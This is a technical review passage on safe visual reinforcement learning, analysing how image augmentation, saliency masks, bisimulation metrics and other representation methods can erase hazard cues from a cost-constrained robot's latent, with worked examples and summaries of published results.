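Both methods set records at the time, but newer agents have overtaken them. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, tested eight simulated tasks with corruptions that switch during the episode. SODA averaged 245 points and SVEA 390, while DreamerV3 scored 562 with no protection against the corruptions. (The comparison isn't like for like, because DreamerV3 has a world model and trained on images with the background removed.)

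The instability also depends on the base algorithm. *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that agents trained with strong augmentation learned hand-manipulation tasks about as well as agents trained with random shift only. These agents used VRL3, a base algorithm with a safeguard against runaway value estimates. *DeGuV* (2025) still lists harder training and slower learning as drawbacks of augmentation.

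Large models can still benefit from augmentation. In *Augmentron* (2026), a vision-language-action (VLA) model fine-tuned on real demonstrations succeeded 66.7% of the time in familiar scenes but only 18.0% of the time with unfamiliar distractor objects. Replacing half of the real data with altered data improved success on all three tasks under all three visual conditions. The robot learned by imitation and had no cost limit.

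### Preserving cost as well as reward

DrQ's condition covers only reward. An agent with a budget also has a cost critic, so it needs two equalities:

$$Q^r(o,a) = Q^r(f(o,\nu),a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q^c(o,a) = Q^c(f(o,\nu),a)$$

Altering a stored image doesn't move anything in the simulator, so the true cost of driving ahead stays the same. The second equality fails when the altered image no longer shows what the cost depends on. This failure is easy to miss when testing reward alone. In the running example, driving through the blue patch earns 10 whether or not the patch is visible.

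The resulting error depends on whether the alteration affects the current image or the next one. If it erases a patch from the current image and the target comes from clean images, as in SVEA, training pairs what looks like clear floor with a high cost. This raises the critic's cost estimate for real clear floor, so the robot becomes more cautious and loses some reward. If the alteration instead erases the patch from the next image, as it can in DrQ, the target is too low and the critic learns to underestimate the cost of approaching a patch.

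Underestimating the cost is the dangerous error. At $\lambda = 1$ the detour scores 7.5, so the robot drives through the patch if its estimated cost falls below 2.5, even though the true cost is 4. If copies without the patch contribute a cost of zero, the estimate falls below 2.5 when augmentation erases the patch from more than 37.5% of the copies.

The multiplier gives some protection, because extra violations during training raise $\lambda$. But the same $\lambda$ applies to every hazard, so the robot would have to be overcautious around the hazards that stay visible to make up for the ones that the altered images often hide.

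### Three alterations in the robot's room

A patch might appear as a strip three pixels wide at the left edge of an 84-pixel image, where the shortest route to the goal turns left across it. Random shift has nine horizontal positions, and two of them push the strip out of the image. This lowers the averaged cost target from 4 to about 3.1, which is still high enough that the robot takes the detour. Random shift also raises the estimated cost of clear floor, but by less. If one image in ten has such a strip, the increase is about 0.1.

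A larger crop, however, can remove details at the edge of the image. Hansen and Wang cut 84-pixel windows out of 100-pixel images, which allows 17 horizontal positions. A three-pixel strip at the left or right edge of the larger image is missing from 14 of them. If the cost targets came from such crops, the average target would fall to about 0.7 and the robot would drive through the patch.

When hazards and goals differ only in colour, large colour changes can make them look the same. Stone and colleagues draw each colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1, from within a distance $\beta$ of its original value. If the hazard is pure blue, $(0,0,1)$, and the goal area is pure green, $(0,1,0)$, a $\beta$ below 0.5 keeps the hazard's blue channel above 0.5 and the goal's below it, so an agent can still learn to tell them apart. When $\beta$ is 0.5 or more, they can both turn the same teal, $(0,0.5,0.5)$.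 If colours are completely random, shapes are identical, and there are as many hazards as goals, the best cost estimate for driving onto either is 2, although the true cost is 4 for a hazard and 0 for a goal.

Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* documentation gives each object a colour setting and a separate setting for whether it counts towards cost. A user could therefore give hazards and goals the same colour without changing which of them count towards cost. This wouldn't affect agents that use the library's simulated lidar, because each type of object has its own lidar channel.

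One solution is to leave important objects out of the randomisation. *Learning Visual Parkour from Generated Images* (2024) does this for a comparison agent. It varies textures, colours, materials and lights every seven frames but leaves a cone unchanged so that the policy can use it as a landmark. *Augmentron* also preserves the robot and the task objects. However, an agent that has only seen blue hazards may fail when their colour changes. Varying hazards and goals within separate colour ranges would be a reasonable compromise.

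An overlay with $\alpha = 0.5$ halves the contrast between patch and floor and adds edges from the photograph. At 1 m/s, the patch is about six pixels high when the robot has to react, so it will usually remain visible. At 2 m/s, it is less than one pixel high at that point, and any stripe in the photograph could hide it. The same overlay may therefore be acceptable for a slow robot but unsafe for a fast one.

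A simulator can identify which pixels belong to hazards, so it could paste them back on top of the overlay. That would restore the missing information but make hazards the only sharp objects in a blended image. The agent might learn to recognize hazards by their sharpness, so it would need a test on ordinary images before being trusted.

### Masks can remove hazards

Some methods learn which pixels matter instead of relying on the designer to protect them. *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) introduces SGQN, which calculates how strongly each pixel affects the reward critic's estimate. It keeps the most influential pixels, blanks the rest, and trains the critic to give the same estimate for the partly blanked image as for the original. It also trains the encoder to predict from an altered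 image which pixels mattered in the clean one.

*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023) adds a small network that multiplies every pixel by a number between 0 and 1 before the image reaches the agent. The network has no separate training objective and learns from the reward critic's errors. Dimming the goal makes the critic's estimates worse, so training reverses it, while dimming a background that augmentation keeps changing makes the estimates steadier. The network adds 0.2% to the number of parameters, compared with about 25% for SGQN.

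Neither method has a cost critic, and the definition of relevance they use is a problem for safety. Grooten and colleagues define a pixel as a distraction if changing it leaves the optimal policy and the optimal reward value the same. For an agent that ignores cost, a flat blue patch fits that definition, because driving over it affects neither reward nor movement. MaDi could dim the patch before the image reaches the encoder, and a cost critic added later in the network would then receive no information about it.

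Estimating reward gives a constrained agent a weak incentive to keep hazards visible. The agent takes detours around hazards, so a patch ahead lowers its reward from 10 to 8. If the mask hides the patches and the agent stops taking detours, the patches no longer affect its reward and the incentive disappears.

Training the mask on the cost critic's errors as well would directly penalize it for removing hazards. The weight given to those errors would matter, because an agent within its cost budget incurs cost on few steps. The number of pixels kept also matters for SGQN, which Grooten and colleagues note usually keeps 2% to 5% of them, or 82 to 205 pixels in a 64-by-64 image. A nearby goal post 26 pixels tall and 8 wide covers 208. Choosing pixels separately for reward and cost would stop the goal from displacing the hazards, but this would also need testing.

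A first-person camera view adds another difficulty. Yuan and colleagues found that SGQN did poorly in indoor navigation and driving, where the agent sees a cluttered scene from its own viewpoint. They attribute this to SGQN being suited to picking out an agent in the centre of the image. The floor robot also has a first-person view, and it never appears in its own images.

### Robust to colour, lost when the camera moves

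The Distracting Control Suite is one of two benchmarks that supply most of the test designs. It changes colours, plays videos in the background or moves the camera, either between episodes or continuously. Stone and colleagues found that agents trained on clean images coped best with new colours and worst with new backgrounds. Combined changes lowered scores by more than multiplying the separate effects would predict. If new colours and a moved camera each left 80% of the score, for instance, both together would leave less than 64%. Training with the changes helped agents handle new backgrounds and camera movement, but hardly helped with new colours.

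RL-ViGen covers a wider range of tasks, including driving, indoor navigation and manipulation. Each agent trains in one fixed setting and is then tested, without further training, under new appearances, lighting, camera views, scene layouts or robot bodies. Yuan and colleagues found no method that was best in every case.

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those scores according to which part of the agent's interaction with its environment had changed. They estimated the training scores from published graphs. The table gives success rates in percent for tasks with a simulated hand, using the hard version of each change.

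| Method | Training | New colours | Moving background and lights | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G, with an encoder pretrained on photographs | 86 | 60 | 56 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 51 |
| SVEA | 51 | 23 | 20 | 10 |
| VRL3, the base algorithm | 90 | 0 | 1 | 22 |

PIE-G kept about two-thirds of its success with new colours and moving backgrounds, but less than a fifth with a moved camera. SGQN did much better than PIE-G with the moved camera, but much worse with new colours and moving backgrounds. A designer who tested only new colours would have chosen PIE-G, the worse method for a robot whose camera might get knocked out of position.

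A small drop in score can also be a sign of a poor policy. In the driving tasks, DrQ lost at most 58% of its score, while every other method lost more than 85% in at least one condition. Wibowo and colleagues interpret this as greater consistency, but DrQ's training score was only 38, compared with about 90 for most of the others. Yuan and colleagues suspect that its policy had collapsed into choosing nearly the same actions regardless of the image. None of these agents had a cost limit, so we can't tell from the scores whether they also hit more things.

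### Adapting while the robot runs

Augmentation requires designers to anticipate the image changes during training. Two methods from 2026 instead respond to corrupted images during execution, one by repairing the image and the other by updating the policy.

Fang and colleagues' image-repair system, ACO-MoE, handles rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light and compression errors. For each frame, it picks one of several specialised networks to restore the image and mark the foreground. In simulation, it then paints everything else a constant colour. DreamerV3 scored 769 on clean images, 562 with switching corruptions and 730 after repair, so repair recovered 81% of the lost score. On one running task, repair raised the score from 13 to 699.

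The method also worked on a real robot arm that placed a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster. With motion blur, repair raised successes from 3 to 35 out of 40. In a dimmed room with added noise, it raised them from 0 to 33 out of 40.

For a safe agent, the foreground must include the hazards. In the simulated tasks, a vision-language model described the relevant objects and a segmentation model turned the descriptions into training masks. If a description for the floor robot mentioned only the goal, the repair network would paint over the hazards. Leaving out mask training is a poor alternative in these tasks, because scores fell by 27% to 84% on seven of the eight without it. The robot-arm version keeps the whole picture, and one variant gives errors on the gripper and task objects up to five times the weight of other errors. Hazards could get the same extra weight. Even then, if haze completely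 hides part of the image, the network can only fill it in with what was common in training, which is mostly clear floor.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, update the policy instead. Their method, SALT, suits VLA models that plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first part and then plan again:

1. Detect a sudden change in the visual features.
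2. Take the unused part of the previous plan, which the model made before the change.
3. Adjust a small set of the model's parameters so that its plan from the new image moves closer to that unused part.
4. Plan again with the adjusted model, and repeat the adjustment at each later replanning step.

The tests used motion, Gaussian, zoom and glass blur as well as fog, each starting partway through an episode. With SALT, average success rose from 43.9% to 53.2% for the model SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 66.0% for the model GR00T N1.7. On a real robot, average task progress rose from 0.49 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, in tests that included switching off the lights and covering a camera with mesh. When the corruption was present from the start, SALT had no clean plan to work from, and success hardly changed.

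An old plan is a reasonable guide to the floor the robot could see when it made the plan, but it can't account for a hazard that comes into range after the fog arrives. SALT would pull the policy towards a route that ignores that hazard. The surprise-based camera selection by Zollicoffer and colleagues has a similar weakness. Fang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues measure return, success or task progress, and neither study uses a cost limit.

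### No direct test of cost

As of December 2026, literature searches find no experiment that trains constrained agents with and without augmentation and reports their cost on unseen images. CRAX trained its image-based agents, including the constrained ones, with random shifts, but tested them on clean images. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent on noisy images, but without a cost limit. Tayal and Nambi come closest. They report cost under unseen colours and lighting, but they compare two ways of training for safety rather than training with and without augmentation.

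The TurtleBot task would be a good first test, because new colours clearly raised SafeVLA's cost there. A researcher could train one version without augmentation, another with random colours on everything, and a third with random colours that keep obstacles and goals distinguishable. All three would need the same budget and the same held-out test colours, and the researcher would need to count encounters as well as cost. If the third version had a lower cost per encounter than the second at a similar reward, that would be direct evidence that augmentation has to preserve the cues for cost.

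## Learning representations that keep hazards and drop distractors

With augmentation, the designer chooses the alterations and the encoder learns to ignore them. Another approach changes the training objective that determines what the encoder stores. The floor robot's latent should contain the blue patches and the goal, but not the wallpaper. Most methods for this come from research on agents that have only a reward, so they can treat a flat hazard as a distractor.

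### Why reconstruction keeps the wallpaper

An encoder trained to reconstruct images usually reduces its loss most by encoding whatever fills most of the picture. Suppose the loss is the sum of squared pixel errors, with each colour channel on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.7 m, a pure blue patch is six pixels high in the robot's image. If it is also ten pixels wide, it covers 60 of the image's 4,096 pixels. Reconstructing it as grey floor adds an error of 0.75 per pixel, or 45 in total. A video playing across the upper half of the image covers 2,048 pixels, so lowering its error by just 0.03 per pixel reduces the loss by 61. If the latent has no room for both, training favours the video. At 2 m, the patch covers about four pixels, so leaving it out adds an error of only 3.

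Safe SLAC's cost prediction encourages the representation to keep hazards, but the robot incurs a cost only once it is inside a patch. *Focus On What Matters* (2024) says that reconstructing everything leads to overfitting to features unrelated to the task. It proposes keeping two kinds of information: whatever the agent's actions directly affect, such as a robot arm, and whatever is associated with the reward, such as the arm and its target. A flat blue patch fits neither category, because the robot can't move it and driving over it doesn't change the reward.

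### A distance based on consequences

Bisimulation gives a more precise definition of what matters. Two states are bisimilar if every sequence of actions leads to the same rewards from both. Exact equality is too strict for continuous problems, so researchers use a bisimulation metric, a distance that is small when two states have similar immediate rewards and similar futures:

$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_a\Big(|r(s_i,a)-r(s_j,a)|+\gamma\,W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid s_i,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s_j,a);\,d\big)\Big)$$

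Here $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If movement is deterministic, $W_1$ is just the distance $d$ between the two next states. The definition is recursive, so a difference in reward ten steps ahead still counts, at a discount. (Some versions multiply the reward term by $1-\gamma$, which only rescales the distance.)

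The distance depends on states rather than pixels, so it is zero when the robot stands in the same place in two rooms that differ only in wallpaper.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the metric into a training method called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). The agent stores its experience as usual. Training then draws a batch of stored steps and shuffles a copy of it to form random pairs. For each pair, the encoder minimises

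$$\Big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid z_i,a_i),\,\hat P(\cdot\mid z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

where $\hat P$ is a learned model of the next latent. $W_2$ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula when both predictions are Gaussian. Suppose two latents are 3 apart, their rewards are 1 and 0.5, and their predicted next latents are 2 apart. With $\gamma=0.99$ the target distance is $0.5+1.98=2.48$, so training moves the two latents closer together. The policy, the critics and the model of the next latent train alongside the encoder.

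On simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds, SLAC, the reconstruction-based agent that Safe SLAC extends, generally performed best. With natural videos in the background, DBC did substantially better than the other methods. A DBC agent trained with moving coloured circles in the background could also cope with natural videos it had never seen. But that agent had seen the background change during training. If every training image has the same carpet, the encoder never sees the same scene on two carpets, so the loss does not train it to ignore carpets.

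### More progress, and harder crashes

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested DBC in the CARLA driving simulator, where a car drives along a highway with 20 other vehicles. They compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), which here learns directly from pixels, and with DeepMDP, which trains its latent to predict rewards and next latents.

| Method | Average distance driven | Crash intensity | Crash intensity per metre |
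|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 123.2 m | 4,604 | 37 |
| DeepMDP | 106.7 m | 1,958 | 18 |
| DBC | 179.0 m | 2,673 | 15 |

DBC drove 68% farther than DeepMDP, but its crash intensity was 37% higher. Dividing average crash intensity by average distance suggests that DBC crashed less per metre and that its higher total came from driving farther. DeepMDP would still more easily meet a budget on crashes per episode.

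The car had no such budget. Its reward was the distance covered in metres, minus a steering penalty and one ten-thousandth of the collision impulse. If crash intensity is in the same units as that impulse, crashes in an average DBC episode lowered the reward by about as much as driving 27 cm less. Training can still push the encoder to represent other vehicles, because hitting one stops the car from making progress, whereas flat patches don't stop the floor robot.

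### How two states become one

Two states of the floor robot have the same robot and goal positions. In the clear state, the floor between the robot and the goal is empty. In the hazard state, a blue patch lies there.

Whatever the robot does, its reward is the same in both states, and so is its movement. Let $D$ be the largest reward-only distance between any two states that differ only in a patch. Taking the same action in both leads to another such pair, so the recursive definition gives

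$$D \le 0+\gamma D$$

Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $D$ must be zero. An exact encoder for this metric therefore gives both states the same latent, and a cost critic that receives the latent can't distinguish them. According to the DBC paper's theory, such an encoder keeps only what influences present or future reward. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues point out that a representation learned for walking would ignore objects that a later task requires the robot to pick up. The encoder would likewise ignore the patch if the designer added a cost limit only after training the encoder on reward.

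The outcome is less certain if the cost critic trains together with the encoder. DBC trains its encoder partly on the critic's loss, so a cost critic would push the two latents apart while the metric loss pulled them together. Whether the encoder keeps information about the patch would then depend on the relative weights of the two losses.

Adding cost to the distance removes the conflict:

$$d_\kappa(s_i,s_j)=\max_a\Big(|r_i-r_j|+\kappa\,|c_i-c_j|+\gamma\,W_1(P_i,P_j;\,d_\kappa)\Big)$$

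where $r_i$, $c_i$ and $P_i$ are the reward, cost and next-state probabilities when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s_i$, and $\kappa$ is a positive weight. In the running example, driving straight through the patch costs 4 in expected future cost, and driving straight across clear floor costs nothing. With $\kappa=1$ the two states are therefore at least 4 apart. Two rooms that differ only in wallpaper still have a distance of zero.

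Taking separate absolute differences for reward and cost prevents the two from cancelling, which can happen if DBC is left unchanged and the cost is subtracted from the reward. With a weight of 1 on the cost, for example, a step with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 would look the same as a step with neither.

Using the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ as the weight would also be a problem, because $\lambda$ falls, possibly to zero, whenever the agent is under budget, and the distance between the clear state and the hazard state would shrink with it. A fixed $\kappa$ is safer, but a small one allows large errors about cost even when the encoder matches its target almost perfectly. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) builds on a known result that the expected future rewards of two states can't differ by more than their distance under the current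 policy. By the same argument, their expected future costs can't differ by more than that distance divided by $\kappa$. Two latents that are 1 apart can then differ by at most 1 unit of cost if $\kappa=1$, but by as much as 10 if $\kappa=0.1$.

### When the policy treats both states alike

The maximum over actions is hard to compute for a robot with continuous controls, so DBC leaves it out and compares what happens under the current policy. This on-policy distance is

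$$d^\pi(s_i,s_j)=|r^\pi_i-r^\pi_j|+\gamma\,W_1(P^\pi_i,P^\pi_j;\,d^\pi)$$

where $r^\pi$ and $P^\pi$ are averages over the actions that the policy takes. Whether the patch creates any distance now depends on how the robot behaves. The table uses the running example, in which driving straight has a reward of 10 and the usual detour has a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5 when the patch is there.

| What the policy does | Reward-only distance | Distance with cost, $\kappa=1$ |
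|---|---|---|
| Drives straight in both states | 0 | 4 |
| Takes the usual detour in both | 0 | 0.5 |
| Takes a wider detour in both and never touches the patch | 0 | 0 |
| Drives straight on clear floor and detours around the patch | At least 2 | At least 2.5 |

If the distance between the two states is based on reward alone, it stays at zero as long as the policy treats them alike. The encoder can then merge them, which forces the policy to keep treating them alike. An agent that has already learned to detour only when necessary is partly protected, because it earns different rewards in the two states.

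The cost term breaks this circle for a robot that drives through patches, but not for one that is equally cautious everywhere. If the robot always takes the wide detour, or never moves, it never incurs a cost from the patch, and the two states can merge. This is harmless at first. But once the robot's cost is under budget, the Lagrangian method lowers $\lambda$ and the robot starts taking shortcuts. Because the latents are merged, it takes them through patches as well as across clear floor. The resulting costs can separate the states again if training continues, but an agent whose training stops before then keeps the merged latent.

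In practice, exploration helps because some random actions take the robot into the patch. DBC also compares individual recorded actions rather than true averages. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022) describes consistent estimation errors in bisimulation methods for continuous actions and proposes a correction. Even with the correction, adding bisimulation to ordinary augmentation improved results in only some environments, and the paper leaves explaining why to future work.

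### SAIR: bisimulation with a cost limit

Lesy and colleagues combine bisimulation with a CMDP in Safety-Aware Invariant Representations (SAIR). SAIR learns latents in which states with equivalent behaviour are close together, while also taking safety into account. They report that it outperforms existing safe reinforcement learning methods in their Distracting Safety Gymnasium when the distractions are dynamic.

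This is the most direct evidence for the approach, but it is hard to assess because the project page doesn't include the loss function, the names of the baselines, or any figures for reward or cost. "Outperforms" could mean more reward at the same cost, less cost at the same reward, or a better mix of the two. The claim is also about dynamic distractions, so it may not hold for a carpet that stays the same throughout an episode.

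Lesy and colleagues say they can't release the algorithm's source code at this time, but they provide trained weights and evaluation scripts. Other researchers could use these to test the agents with hazards and goals recoloured separately, but they couldn't retrain SAIR without its safety component to measure how much that component contributes.

### Cost signals that are too rare

Any method that compares costs needs examples with different costs. Suppose an agent incurs cost on 2.5% of its steps, as it would with a budget of 25 in a 1,000-step episode. The chance that exactly one step in a random pair incurs cost is 4.9%, so a batch of 128 pairs contains about six useful ones. With a budget of 2, the chance falls to 0.4%, which gives about one useful pair in every two batches.

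Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found that DBC has trouble when rewards are similarly rare. If nearly every reward is zero, an encoder that maps all states to one point has almost no loss, because the differences between states' latents, rewards and predicted next latents are almost all zero. The encoder may settle on this mapping before the agent has found enough reward to separate the states. They call this embedding collapse.

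Latents can also grow too large, because DBC's loss doesn't limit their size. On a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards, they grew until learning broke down. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that a true bisimulation distance can't exceed the range of the reward divided by $1-\gamma$, which is 100 for rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$. Keeping the latents within such a limit stabilised training, and the agent reached the maximum score. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step and $\kappa=1$, the limit would have to double to 200.

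To prevent collapse, they add a bonus for reaching situations that the model predicts badly, and they train the latent so that a network can infer the action from two successive latents. Neither method is well suited to hazards. A flat patch doesn't affect how an action moves the robot, so the encoder can drop it without making actions harder to infer. The world model that left out the block in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues was also trained partly by inferring actions. The bonus could send the robot into unfamiliar patches, which would produce more examples of cost but also more violations during training.

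For a constrained agent, a partial collapse may be more dangerous than a complete one. Frequent rewards for approaching the goal would keep information about the goal in the latent, so reward would look normal throughout training even as the latent lost the difference between clear floor and hazard patches.

### A smoother target for safety

Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, deal with rare costs by changing what the latent has to predict. Much as ShieldVLA's safety critic looks for the worst moment ahead, their feasibility score takes the largest discounted cost ahead instead of the sum:

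$$F^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\max_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Suppose the robot is ten steps from a patch and $\gamma=0.99$. Its discounted future cost is 16.5 if it will spend 20 steps crossing the patch, but 1.8 if it will cross only a corner in two steps. The feasibility score is 0.90 in both cases because it depends only on how soon the robot first enters. When cost is either 0 or 1 and $\gamma$ approaches 1, one minus the score is the probability that the rest of the episode is free of cost.

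The encoder learns to predict the next latent from the current latent and action, and the feasibility score from the latent alone. The target for the score at each step is the larger of the current cost and the discounted prediction for the next step, so states that lead to the patch also get high scores. Because the true score also depends on the action, the network predicts a distribution over several ranges of values. The policy and critics then learn from the latent with an ordinary safe reinforcement learning algorithm. The cost critic still adds up cost, so the budget keeps its usual meaning.

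Cen and colleagues prove that, along any single trajectory, the feasibility score changes no more per step on average than the summed cost does. Part of that advantage comes from scale. In the 20-step crossing, the summed cost rises to 18.2 and the score rises to 1 before each falls back to zero, so dividing the summed cost by 18.2 makes the total change the same for both. The researchers' comparison on a navigation task is more persuasive. They rescaled both quantities and plotted the learned targets over the floor, and the score was much less noisy and matched the unsafe areas better.

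The discount factor $\gamma$ should not be too close to 1. An agent with a budget of 25 may enter some patch in nearly every episode, so the score would then be near 1 almost everywhere and depend little on the patch ahead. At $\gamma=0.99$, a patch 100 steps away contributes only 0.37.

They tested the method on six tasks with vector inputs and three with images, all from Safety-Gymnasium. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier ways of learning representations, especially under stricter limits. The experiments didn't vary the appearance of the tasks, so they don't show whether the latent would still keep a hazard patch on a new carpet. The objective encourages the encoder to keep hazards, but only weakly encourages it to drop distractors, because no term makes two images of the same state share a latent.

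### Adding the number of steps to danger

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) give the policy a safety prediction as an extra input. A separate network estimates how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state. It outputs a probability for each range of steps, for example 60% for one to four and 10% for five to eight, up to a horizon of 80 steps in the navigation tasks. When the observations are images, the agent joins these probabilities to the encoder's output.

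After each episode, the software labels every state in the agent's trajectory with the number of steps until the next cost. One entry into a patch can therefore provide labels for dozens of earlier images, most of which had no cost. States with no cost within the horizon get the maximum label.

The motivation was excessive caution rather than changes to the images. In a small grid world, an agent that received heavy penalties for entering water only moved back and forth among a few squares near its starting point. Given the true distance to the nearest water, the agent learned to reach the goal.

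They also tried three kinds of sensor on a Safety Gym navigation task, using constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method designed to enforce the cost limit at every update. Costs are averages per 100 steps over all of training, and the limit corresponds to 1.0.

| Sensor | Reward, CPO alone | Reward with safety input | Cost, CPO alone | Cost with safety input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 6.45 | 11.63 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
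| Depth camera | 3.78 | 9.44 | 1.91 | 1.66 |
| Colour camera | 2.54 | 8.13 | 2.00 | 1.70 |

With a colour camera, the added input more than tripled the reward but cut total cost by only 15%. That difference of 0.3 is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. Mani and colleagues list a 30% improvement, which matches the fall in the excess over the cost limit, from 1.0 to 0.7. Both agents were well over the limit on average during training.

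None of their experiments changes the appearance of the scene. The safety network uses the same camera as the encoder, so both could fail together. If a new carpet hid the patch from both, the extra input would indicate that danger was at least 80 steps away, and the policy would have learned to rely on it. One advantage of a separate network is that background detail can't displace information about hazards to improve a reconstruction. The safety latent in the maze experiment benefited from a similar separation.

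The labels also depend on the robot's behaviour. If the robot has recently gone around every patch, the images of those patches are labelled safe. Mani and colleagues keep experience from a range of recent policies, which helped more than using the current policy alone. But old experience is eventually deleted, including the examples of what happens when the robot drives straight ahead.

### How much of the benefit comes from the metric?

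*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of bisimulation and related distances. It compares five methods, including DBC and the version by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong with limited latents, against ordinary agents on 20 tasks with vector inputs and 14 with images, in 370 combinations of task and distraction.

The metric mattered less than earlier work had suggested. SAC and DeepMDP, which have no metric loss, were strong competitors. The best method on vector inputs did well largely because it predicted the next latent and normalised the latents to control their scale. When Luo and colleagues trained the encoder on the metric loss alone, learning a distance helped only marginally. They also found that greyscale background videos, a common test in earlier papers, made the tasks only slightly harder, whereas random noise on every pixel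 remained difficult.

Besides reward, they measured how well each encoder filters out distractions. An ideal encoder gives two images the same latent if and only if they show the same underlying state. This is also a good test for a constrained agent, but only if "state" includes hazards. In their formal setting, noise is anything that changes independently of the agent's actions and has no effect on reward or on the task-relevant state. A stationary flat patch meets that definition, so an encoder could filter perfectly by deleting every patch.

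A safety version of the test would need three images: clear grey floor, clear carpet, and grey floor with a patch. A good encoder would map the two clear floors to nearly the same latent and the floor with the patch to a distant one. Luo and colleagues measured reward and filtering but not cost, so their ranking may not hold for constrained agents. Their results do suggest that, before using a bisimulation metric, it is worth trying a normalised latent trained to predict the reward, the cost and the next latent, without image reconstruction.

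### Bisimulation without a distance

Bisimulation itself can also do without an explicit distance. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, introduce VIBES, which replaces the part of Dreamer that learns the world model. Dreamer's usual objective makes the latent carry anything from past images that helps to reconstruct the next one. VIBES instead maximises, at each step,

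$$\log\frac{\hat p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})}{\hat p_{\text{adv}}(z_t\mid \text{full history})}+\log \hat p(r_t\mid z_t,a_t)$$

The numerator comes from a model that predicts the next latent from only the previous latent and action. The denominator comes from an adversary, a second network that makes the same prediction but also has access to all earlier images. If the adversary predicts better, the previous latent has lost useful information, and training adjusts the encoder to restore it. The last term trains the latent to predict the reward.

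VIBES, without any augmentation, had the highest average return of the methods compared on the Distracting Control Suite. On robot manipulation tasks with realistic indoor scenes as backgrounds, its results did not differ significantly from those of a DreamerV3 model with more than three times as many learned parameters. Freed and colleagues also found that its latents generalised to unseen distractors.

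They acknowledge that their theory has limits. Their proof that the best possible solution groups histories by bisimulation assumes that the latent can meet both conditions exactly, which the noise in their encoder makes impossible. For the method they use in practice, they prove that training reduces the amount of missing information. Neither result guarantees that the latent drops distractors, because a latent that stored everything would also satisfy the objective. The pressure to discard them comes from the latent's limited capacity, and the evidence that this works is experimental.

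For the floor robot, that pressure could remove the patch from the latents, because the reward term doesn't depend on it. The patch is visible in the adversary's input images, but it doesn't help the adversary predict latents that contain nothing about patches, so the encoder gets no signal to encode the patch again. VIBES has no cost term, and its experiments measure return.

Adding $\log \hat p(c_t\mid z_t,a_t)$ would change this by requiring the latent to show whether the robot is inside a patch. Information about a patch one metre ahead would then help the adversary predict the latent for when the robot is inside it, so the encoder would have to store the patch before the robot reached it. The wallpaper would still not help with any of the predictions.
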